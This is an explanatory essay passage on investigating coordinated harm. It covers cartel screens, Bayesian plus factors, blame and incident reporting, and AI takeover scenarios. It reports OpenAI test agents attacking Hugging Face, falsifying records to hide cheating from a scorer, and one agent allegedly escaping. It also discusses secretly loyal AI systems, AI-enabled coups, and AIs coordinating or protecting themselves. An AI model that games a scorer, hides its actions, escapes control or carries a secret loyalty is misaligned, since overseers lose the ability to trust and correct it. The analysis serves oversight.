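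The charge still has to match what the firm did. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and neither report contains evidence of any. OpenAI ran dangerous tests with too little monitoring and restarted them without understanding a warning, but it did not order a break-in. A court can examine these narrower failings without deciding what an AI agent intended.

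Naming only the company also has a drawback Rakoff would recognise, since nobody who made a decision at OpenAI has so far had to answer for it personally in this case. California's complaint does list 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

### Suing one developer when others have similar incidents

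OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. Reuters mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and says companies are racing to develop more capable models. A court order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals. If careful testing is slow, the order might help them by slowing OpenAI down, and OpenAI would have one more reason to do only what the order requires.

But other developers' incidents don't excuse OpenAI's, and enforcement has to start with some developer. A ruling that careless testing can be a public nuisance would also worry Anthropic and Meta, which are both based in California. They would learn from it what a court expects before the next incident, which they might not learn from an agreement between OpenAI and the state. The attack on Hugging Face is a good case for setting that precedent, because the victim was an outside company and OpenAI has already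 published much of the evidence.

That last advantage is also a danger, because it could lead a rival to conclude that it is safer to look less closely and publish less. OpenAI investigated, invited outsiders in and published two long accounts, and California can now use those accounts against it. Reason's warning about hospitals that investigate the nurse after every error also applies to companies, and the outside researchers had the same worry about their own report.

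The complaint's figures suggest the opposite. If OpenAI had made 27 incidents public and told investigators of more than 80, then voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of them, and it took an official inquiry to find that out. Nobody has comparable figures for the other developers. California could ask them the same question it asked OpenAI. Until it does, a company may be reporting few incidents only because it hasn't been subpoenaed.

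## How to tell deliberate coordination from structural failure

Few investigators can read a suspect's reasoning the way those examining OpenAI's agents could. They usually start with less, such as prices that look too high or several failures in one week. They can first run statistical tests that take little effort, then look for signs of an agreement, and then ask separately whether acting against anyone would help.

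### What a screen can find

Harrington and Imhof stress in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* that a screen can justify investigating firms but can't prove that they colluded. In South Africa, a screen gave officials grounds to raid cement makers. Firms then applied for leniency, and the case ended in convictions.

Authorities could instead look for markets where collusion would be easy, such as those with two sellers of identical products. Harrington and Imhof doubt this would help much, because probably only a small fraction of such markets contain a cartel. They prefer to examine firms' behavior and describe three kinds of suspicious pattern.

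A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than competition, such as unusually steady prices. Cartel members have to coordinate each price change, so their prices respond less to changes in cost or demand than those of competing firms. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and her co-authors compared prices and costs during and after a frozen perch cartel using the coefficient of variation, the measure Li applied to posting times on Moltbook. The coefficient for prices was 0.022 during the cartel and 0.095 afterwards. For costs it rose from 0.158 to 0.221, a much smaller increase proportionally, so steadier costs alone can't explain the steadier prices.

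A structural break is an abrupt change in how prices behave. For example, Mexico's largest public health provider paid a high, stable price for insulin until its suppliers' cartel collapsed. The price then dropped sharply and began to vary.

An anomaly is a pattern that competition doesn't explain, such as the missing odd eighths on Nasdaq. Researchers found another in thousands of auctions where the lowest bidder won a government contract. Hardly any firm's bid was close to its lowest rival bid. Competing firms should not have left such gaps, because a firm that expected to win by a wide margin could have asked for a little more and still won. A cartel would produce these gaps because it chooses the winner in advance, and its other members bid well above the winner to be safe.

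### Why most alarms can be false

The price pattern that suggests collusion can vary by market. Steady prices pointed to a cartel in frozen perch, but the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports that unusually volatile rates can be a sign of collusion in LIBOR and EURIBOR. That makes sense if banks push a rate up one day and down another to suit their contracts.

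Cartels can also learn what the authorities look for and disguise their pricing by raising prices slowly or varying them a little, though Harrington and Imhof point out that this reduces their profit. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) recommend "safe" tests, which competitive firms almost always pass whatever their market is like. They prove that screening with such tests is better than doing nothing, even when cartels adapt. Tests that protect honest firms this well probably also let more cartels pass.

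Price screens cannot show how firms came to coordinate. The OECD (2013) warns that screens fail to separate explicit from tacit collusion, so a screen could flag both De Bijl's ice cream sellers, who only watch each other, and a pair who had made an agreement.

Cartels are also rare, so even a fairly accurate screen can flag mostly markets that have none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel. A screen that catches 80 per cent of the cartels and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other markets would flag 16 markets with cartels and 49 without. About three out of four flagged markets would have no cartel, even though the screen classifies nearly 95 per cent of all markets correctly.

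This affects how to read published accuracy rates. Harrington and Imhof report that a machine-learning screen correctly classified 84 per cent of 584 Swiss construction tenders. A screen that misclassified 16 per cent of cartels and 16 per cent of other markets would flag about 17 of the 20 cartels and 157 other markets. Rather than rely on single tenders, Harrington and Imhof sensibly suggest a closer look when, for example, more than half the tenders in a region appear rigged.

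The Swiss cartels also included every bidder, which made them easier to spot. When researchers added five simulated honest bids to each rigged tender, accuracy was 76 per cent. Examining the bids in groups of three or four raised it to 86 per cent, because some groups still contained only cartel members.

Competition Policy International (2023) advises using several screens because no single screen finds every cartel. If investigators ran a second screen on the 65 flagged markets, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors, it would flag about 13 cartels and two or three other markets. But two tests of price stability would both flag a market where long contracts keep prices fixed, so the second flag would add almost no evidence of a cartel.

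### What courts want besides parallel conduct

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the complaint because each company could have decided on its own not to expand. It held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable.

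The Court was worried about the expense of searching the other side's files, which can account for as much as 90 per cent of the cost of a lawsuit. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid that expense. But conspirators keep the best evidence in those files, so a justified claim may fail for lack of evidence that a search would have uncovered. This matters less to government investigators, who can often demand documents before they sue.

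Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) defines them as conduct and outcomes, beyond parallel behaviour, that fit explicit coordination much better than they fit independent decisions.

Some plus factors are acts that would hurt a firm unless its rivals cooperated. The vitamin makers Roche and BASF agreed on a policy of "price before volume", under which staff protected high prices instead of chasing sales. When products are nearly identical, a firm that did this alone would quickly lose customers. Such acts are weaker evidence of coordination when software makes the decisions, because a program may act against its owner's interest by mistake. Tran and Yu's share-trading programs, for example, learned from early bad luck to pass up profitable trades.

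Communication between rivals is usually stronger evidence of coordination, but investigators should ask why the sender shared the information. If a firm knows what its rival charged each customer last quarter, the rival probably told it, and Kovacic and colleagues see no reason for a firm that is competing to share those prices. Landlords who used RealPage could give a reason, since they supplied data in return for pricing advice. That explains why a landlord took part, but it doesn't make pooling rivals' data harmless.

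Punishing a firm that undercuts the others is another sign, as when Nasdaq dealers refused to trade with competitors who narrowed their spreads. But Q-learning programs can learn to punish price cuts without any agreement, so punishment shows coordination but doesn't prove that sellers agreed to it. Sellers can also have an agreement without punishing anyone. Kovacic and colleagues think modern cartels rely more on monitoring and on evening out gains. For example, a member that has sold more than its share may have to buy goods from one that has sold less, at the cartel's high price.

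Concealment, including invented excuses for suspicious conduct, is also evidence of deliberate coordination. People who hide something usually expect others to object to it, but what they are hiding may not be a conspiracy. OpenAI's test agents falsified records to hide their cheating from a scorer. By contrast, the Nasdaq dealers hardly hid their convention.

Kovacic and colleagues also consider how hard buyers resist high prices, a test that courts often apply without stating it. Industrial buyers can invite new bids, threaten to switch suppliers or bluff about a better offer. If a high price survives these tactics, the sellers are probably doing more than watching one another's prices. Only two companies made one form of vitamin A in the 1990s, and even they needed an explicit agreement to raise prices to monopoly levels. Tenants and motorists mostly accept the advertised price or go elsewhere,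 so a persistently high rent or petrol price is weaker evidence of an agreement.

### How far a clue should move suspicion

Suppose investigators believe that one in ten markets of a certain kind has a cartel, and then find a clue that is six times likelier under collusion. In 100 such markets, the clue might turn up in 6 of the 10 with cartels and 9 of the 90 without. Of the 15 markets with the clue, 6 have cartels, so the probability rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The general rule is

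new odds = old odds × strength of the clue

where the strength is how often the clue appears with a cartel divided by how often it appears without one. Here, odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9.

Kovacic and colleagues give two illustrations. If 15 per cent of cartels adopt "price before volume" but only 0.1 per cent of competing industries do, the strategy is 150 times as common among cartels, and observing it would raise a 10 per cent suspicion of collusion to 94 per cent. If market shares are stable in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, stable shares are 3.3 times as common among cartels, and observing them would raise the same suspicion only to 27 per cent.

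These figures are illustrative. If 1 per cent of competing industries put price before volume, instead of 0.1 per cent, the 94 per cent would fall to 63 per cent. Lists of convicted cartels can't supply the true figure because they contain no innocent firms, and the cartels that authorities catch may differ from those they miss. The figure has to come from economic reasoning instead, so a precise-looking probability may rest largely on judgement.

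A second clue that is also six times as likely under collusion would raise the probability of collusion from 40 to 80 per cent, provided it is independent of the first. Suppose the first clue is a recording of a dealer complaining about a rival's low price, and the second is a colleague's email about the same complaint. Once the dealer had complained, someone would probably have mentioned it whether or not there was a cartel. If such an email turns up in 95 per cent of cases with a cartel and 90 per cent of cases without one, it raises the probability only from 40 to 41 per cent. Investigators therefore have to judge a second clue by how much it adds to the first.

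The same applies to the pattern that started an investigation. In the invented example of 1,000 markets, about a quarter of those the screen flagged had cartels. Investigators can start from a 25 per cent chance of a cartel, but that figure already takes the odd prices into account, so they shouldn't count the prices again as a plus factor.

Judges often make the opposite mistake by assessing plus factors one at a time and finding each insufficient on its own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) describes dozens of such cases. If the initial probability of collusion is 10 per cent and two independent clues are each six times as likely to appear with collusion as without it, either clue alone raises the probability to 40 per cent, while both together raise it to 80 per cent.

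Some clues are even stronger in combination than that calculation suggests. Stable market shares mean little on their own in an industry like linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, where machines run day and night and output hardly changes. Spare capacity is also common. But if prices are rising and market shares stay the same even though every firm could produce more, it is hard to see why no firm is trying to take customers from the others.

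### Would acting against the culprit help?

Whether a culprit is guilty is a separate question from whether acting against him would be useful. To answer the second, investigators need to estimate how much harm would continue without him, how soon somebody would replace him, and whether others would change their behavior.

The best way to judge an actor's contribution is often to look at what happened in the actor's absence, such as in the minutes after Sarao switched off his program or the weeks after McColo lost its connection. Similarly, the length of earlier vacancies can indicate how quickly a replacement would appear.

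To combine the three estimates, suppose a fraud costs victims 100 a month, of which the ringleader accounts for 40. If police arrest him and rivals gradually take over his share during the next three months, his removal saves about 60. If the news also frightens others enough to cut losses by 5 a month for a year, that saves another 60. But if rivals fight over his customers and cause an extra 20 a month in losses for six months, the added 120 cancels both savings.

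The cases in the earlier sections show how loosely guilt and usefulness go together.

| Case | Did anyone show a culprit? | Did acting against it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq dealers | Recordings showed dealers pressing others, but no court ruled | Spreads narrowed after exposure, and new rules narrowed them further |
| LIBOR traders | They made the requests, but courts quashed most convictions | The scandal probably hastened reform |
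| Poster sellers | Yes, by guilty plea | It set a precedent, with an unknown effect on prices |
| RealPage | It admitted nothing, and no court ruled | Its product changed, but it is too early to judge rents |
| Sarao and the flash crash | Yes for spoofing, but hardly for the crash | Trading pauses offer better protection against another crash |
| FAA outage | Officials and companies still disagree | Blocking two sites steadied the network |
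| McColo | Yes, as host to six botnets' servers | Spam more than halved, then recovered in four months |
| LockBit | Yes | The group shrank, but ransomware attacks increased overall |
| Mexican cartel leaders | Yes | Killings often rose for some months |
| Boston gangs | Yes | Youth killings fell, but critics dispute how much Ceasefire contributed |
| Moltbook's four busiest accounts | Probably one operator, whom nobody has named | Their activity collapsed for unknown reasons |
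| OpenAI's test agents | Yes, from OpenAI's own records | Hugging Face locked them out, but another agent allegedly escaped in September |

These cases aren't a random sample, and in several of them something else changed at the same time, so counting the rows would not show how often a culprit-focused response works. But the results against LockBit and the cartel leaders were disappointing even though the evidence of guilt was strong. The FAA's quick fix did not require a culprit.

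### Acting before the facts are in

Investigators often have to decide while they are still unsure. Kovacic and colleagues suggest comparing the costs of the two possible errors. If acting against an innocent party does harm h₁, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm h₂, then acting is the better choice when the probability of guilt is greater than

h₁ ÷ (h₁ + h₂)

If the rough standard for criminal cases is a 90 per cent probability of guilt, it treats convicting an innocent party as nine times worse than letting a guilty one go. Missing a cartel is expensive too. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) cites a survey in which collusion typically raised prices by about 25 per cent.

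The formula gives a different threshold for each step an authority might take, as these invented costs show.

| Step | Harm if the target is innocent | Harm prevented if it is guilty | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order it to keep its records | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Pause its activity for a month | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Close it down for good | 900 | 100 | 90% |

An investigator who is 40 per cent sure should therefore order the company to keep its records and probably pause its activity, but not close it down. If others would quickly restore 70 per cent of the harm, however, the pause prevents only 15 units of harm instead of 50, and the certainty needed to justify it rises from 17 to 40 per cent. The investigator then has no more reason to order a pause than not to, although the evidence of guilt is the same.

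Preserving evidence should come first because it takes little effort and may be impossible later. When OpenAI rebuilt a service, for example, the rebuild erased its agents' earlier messages. Investigators can also gather a lot of evidence without alerting anyone. The Swiss competition authority designed its screens to use only published bid records so that suspects wouldn't notice it collecting data.

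After that, reversible steps are better than irreversible ones. The FAA's contractor could reconnect the two sites it had blocked, but no court can give Tom Hayes back his years in prison. A temporary measure can still do lasting damage if officials forget to lift it, so it needs an end date. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) also discusses settlements that bind firms without a trial, and measures to contain collusion that authorities can't tackle directly.

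Structural repairs don't depend on who was guilty, so they can go ahead during the investigation, as the Justice Department urged for Nasdaq. Engineers should copy the old system first, because repairing it may destroy evidence. Repairing and investigating at the same time also makes it harder to tell which one worked, but that is acceptable when people are still getting hurt.

### Does blame make witnesses silent?

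The downsides considered in these examples don't include the one James Reason raised, that people who fear blame stop reporting mistakes. Aviation has tested this claim more than most fields have.

*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) recounts that a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of flight safety reports in 1997. The next year, the authority received half as many as in 1996. In 2001, the Danish parliament made reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. According to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), a paper Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency, reports then increased by more than 75 per cent.

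The same law also made it illegal not to report, which could explain much of the increase. The earlier fall is less ambiguous evidence, but it followed a loss of confidentiality, not a prosecution. A Dutch case is closer to what the objection describes. Police prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's airport, and FlightGlobal reports that controllers' incident reports then halved. An official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had seen no such fall across the continent.

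Fear can also distort what people report. In *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, Dekker and Laursen (2007) followed an organisation for two years as it began sending reports to a confidential safety team instead of to line managers, who reprimanded people. Under the old system, staff had confessed readily but told their managers as little as possible, because a quick admission of human error ended the questions. One admitted that he had lied with his manager's encouragement. After the change, staff reported more, and in more useful detail. In interviews, they said this was mainly because they felt they could make a difference, and less because punishment had ended. The study covered only one organisation and had no comparison group, but it suggests that removing blame achieves little if nobody acts on the reports.

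More reports don't necessarily mean more safety. FlightGlobal covered a study for Eurocontrol in which European air traffic control had improved in every aspect of safety except incident reporting.

The United States deals with the problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. In 1976 the FAA asked NASA to run a confidential reporting system because it recognised that pilots would not trust the agency that could penalise them (AOPA, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA's *CALLBACK* reports that the system receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The FAA can't use them to penalise anyone, but the protection excludes accidents and criminal offences (Angle of Attack, *FAR Decoded*).

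Those exceptions make it possible to pursue deliberate wrongdoing, but they also leave a pilot unprotected after an accident, when investigators may most need him to be frank. But people who did wrong on purpose rarely report themselves under any system, so investigators lose little by pursuing them. The witnesses they risk losing are people like the technician in Arkansas or OpenAI's on-call staff, who may have made an honest mistake and know how it happened. Investigators could promise such people that nobody will use their accounts against them, and still pursue a manager who lied about a test.

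## What the tests imply for a developing AI takeover

Investigators who suspected that AI was taking over a country would have to consider three explanations. People might be losing influence simply because AI does more and more of the work. A small group might be using AI to seize power. AI systems might be coordinating to pursue goals that no human gave them. All three could be happening at once.

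### Losing influence when nobody takes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they cannot run without human participation. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers willing to carry out orders. An ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that believe in it.

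If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments depend less on people. A firm that insists on people checking every decision loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people control less of what the economy produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, just as some governments with oil revenue can ignore their citizens. Repairing one of these relationships can damage another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains leverage over them just when it no longer needs their taxes.

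All of this can happen without a plan, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss arrests, but their argument implies that arrests would not help. An executive who hands decisions to AI is responding to competitors, and his successor would face the same ones. If a court ordered one model shut down, the firm would buy another. Shutting down every AI system would stop the process, but it would do so by imposing a new rule on everyone rather than by removing a culprit.

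The argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. Voters might also impose limits while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues agree that limits would help, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them. Voters would also have to notice the problem in time, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the decline until they had given up their authority.

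### Coups and secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a takeover that does have culprits. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A leader who had replaced such people with AI systems built to obey him would not face such refusals.

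An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve an institution but really works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is most likely to create such a system. He could start with the AI systems that do the company's research, and have other AI systems do the engineering so that no employee needed to know. The research systems would then build the same loyalty into each new generation. Eventually an army might buy robots whose software came from these systems.

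When Davidson and colleagues wrote, researchers had trained AI systems to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues expected secret loyalties to become much easier to insert once AI systems did most AI research. They expected detection methods to improve too, but thought outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

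Prosecutors should pursue a group that plans a coup, but arresting its leader might not be enough. A drug cartel leader's deputies can change sides once he is in prison, whereas AI systems trained to serve a coup leader might carry on after his arrest. Investigators would have to trace those systems and every system descended from them, shut them all down, and check their replacements.

AI systems might also conspire without any human leader. OpenAI's test agents did something like this on a small scale when hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean army's coup of 1973, and suggests that AI systems, like human plotters, might give very few warning signs. That is speculation, but if it is right, a lack of warning signs would be only weak evidence of safety.

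### How a trend can hide a plot

A general loss of human influence makes a coup easier. Once a ministry has replaced most of its staff with software, a plotter has fewer people to win over and fewer who might report him. The trend also gives him an excuse, because if he gradually replaces officials and widens the software's authority, each step will look like what honest managers elsewhere are doing to save money. Like the banker Rakoff quotes, he could blame competition and be partly right.

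The result may be hard to classify even afterwards. An interview with Rose Hadshar by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a future in which elections continue and voters, who are getting richer, choose whichever candidate offers them the most. Behind the scenes, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Some may have schemed for this power, while others may have drifted into it as their companies grew.

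A human conspiracy can also turn into an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup could succeed at first, but the systems could then seize power for themselves. So investigators who find a human conspirator still need to examine the AI systems that person used.

### A year of automated purchasing

Suppose a state spends 60 billion a year through ten ministries, on everything from vaccines to radar. In January, AI systems rank the bids for each contract and officials choose the winner. The officials nearly always agree with the ranking, so in April the finance minister lets the systems award contracts of up to 1 million by themselves. By September the limit is 50 million, and half the purchasing staff have left. By December the systems are drafting the tenders as well and awarding 90 per cent of the money.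 A fifth of it goes to six companies that hardly anyone had heard of a year earlier.

Much of what a journalist would notice fits all three explanations. Officials approve the largest contracts in seconds, the contracts are too long for anyone to read, and the limit keeps rising. All ten ministries might even make the same strange decision on the same day without coordination, because they might all use the same model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through developer interfaces. A fault in one company's model could therefore appear in many organisations at once.

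Other findings would be more informative, though each has a rival explanation.

| Finding | Points mainly to | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries automated first where it saved the most, and neighbouring countries did the same | A trend | A plotter is using the trend as cover |
| The six companies have a hidden owner, a friend of the official who proposed the higher limits | A human group | Ordinary corruption with no wider aim |
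| The systems favour the six companies only when they can see the bidders' names | A human group | The training data happened to praise those companies |
| Systems in different ministries exchange messages that no purchase requires | AI coordination | A person told them to |
| The systems buy computing capacity for their own use and falsify the records | AI coordination | They are secretly loyal to someone who wants that capacity |

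Investigators could check for favouritism by rerunning 500 old tenders on a copy of the system with the bidders' names removed. If the six companies won 100 originally but only 40 in the rerun, the system is responding to who is bidding, though the test doesn't show who made it do so.

An example with invented probabilities shows how far the result should change the investigators' minds. Suppose they start out 90 per cent sure that this is only a trend, and give 8 per cent to a human group and 2 per cent to AI coordination. The quick approvals are equally likely under all three explanations, so they don't change these figures. But suppose favouritism this strong would turn up in 2 per cent of cases where there is only a trend, 40 per cent of those with a human group behind them and 10 per cent of those with AI coordination. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching rate gives 1.8,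 3.2 and 0.2. Dividing each by their total gives about 35 per cent for a trend, 62 per cent for a human group and 4 per cent for AI coordination.

A human group is now the most likely explanation, but the chance that nobody planned anything is still more than one in three. These odds justify preserving the records and suspending new awards to the six companies, but they are nowhere near enough to convict anybody.

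The state could also return one ministry to human buyers for a month without warning. If there is only a trend, that ministry's purchases will become slower and more expensive, and little else will change. If a human group is responsible, someone may press the minister to end the trial. If the systems are coordinating, those in the other nine ministries may send the six companies extra orders to replace the lost ones. But a patient conspirator, human or AI, would do nothing for a month, so an uneventful trial wouldn't clear anyone. Investigators should also avoid analysing the evidence with the model they are investigating, which might protect itself or whoever really controls it.

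Suppose they prove that the companies' owner bribed an engineer to alter the systems. Prosecuting both men would be right, and it would stop that fraud. But the ministries would still be spending tens of billions through software that hardly anyone checks, and somebody else could bribe another engineer.

Shutting down the systems might do more harm than leaving them on. With half the buyers gone, hospitals could run short of medicines within weeks. The state can credibly threaten a shutdown only if it has kept enough trained staff to buy essential goods by hand, so it would need to make that structural reform before acting against the culprit.

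Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Then a ministry could switch off one system and use another. The providers would have to be actually independent, since two vendors may be selling the same developer's model under different brands. Davidson and colleagues also warn that even quite different systems could share a secret loyalty if the same compromised AI researchers had designed them.

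### Shutting down a developer

If the model itself were the problem, the state might want to act against its developer. This is easier because a few companies control most of what a developer needs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. Four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the specialised packaging and memory that AI chips required in 2025.

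A few companies also own most of the chips themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. A government with authority over those cloud companies could therefore stop either developer within hours, as two internet firms stopped McColo. Cutting off the supply of new chips would take much longer to work, because the chips already in data centres would keep running.

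But rivals would soon fill the gap. Other leading developers are already building similar systems, and Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories leave much of the world's AI computing power unused, so a rival could rent some of it to expand. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. For hacking and other computer security skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. All these figures compare released models, and developers may have better ones they haven't released.

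Once a dangerous model is public, a shutdown cannot remove it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, stresses this and recommends using open-weight models' lag behind the frontier to strengthen defences. OpenAI could lock away the research models behind the Hugging Face attack because it held the only copies, but nobody could do that with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

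A lag of 93 days would mean a delay of 93 days if open-weight developers kept improving at the leaders' recent pace. The delay could be longer if they have been relying on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, because closing the leading developer would then slow them down. Many people suspect Chinese laboratories of distillation, though several of the laboratories deny it.

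Governments and companies may also be able to lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips, together with developers' defences against distillation, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Kimi's 93-day lag suggests that this prediction has not come true yet, at least for general ability.

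Shutting down a developer could even make a coup more likely. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk significantly higher when only one project is building the most advanced AI, because no outsider then has the expertise to check its systems. A government that closed one of two leading laboratories would create this situation. It would also show that a few officials can decide who may develop advanced AI, a power that plotters would want.

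### Does reform come first, or does it need time?

People who put system design first can point to the procurement scenario, where a prosecution leaves the unchecked software in place. Their view holds only if ordinary competition is causing most of the loss of influence, reformers succeed while voters and workers still have some leverage, and no person or AI system is close to irreversibly seizing power.

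Countries would have to act together too. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least say. They also admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so waiting for the right design may take a long time.

The opposing view is that stopping particular actors gives reform the time it needs. This works only if investigators can identify the target and switch it off, which rules out a model whose weights are public. The delay also has to be long enough. Suppose it takes three months to bring back human approval for large contracts and two years to rebuild the state's purchasing staff. A delay of three to seven months would cover the first reform but not the second. To gain two years, governments would have to stop several developers or restrict chips across the industry,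 which would mean changing the rules for everyone.

Somebody also has to use the time gained by stopping a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that many Americans exaggerate China's strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If no lead is ever considered large enough, stopping one developer will only give the others a chance to get further ahead.

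The case for acting early becomes stronger if AI research speeds up. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40 per cent chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A developer that automated its research a few months before its rivals might soon be too powerful for anyone to stop. If investigators caught its chief executive planting secret loyalties in its AI systems, they would have to shut the project down at once, even if nobody had yet agreed on what should replace it.
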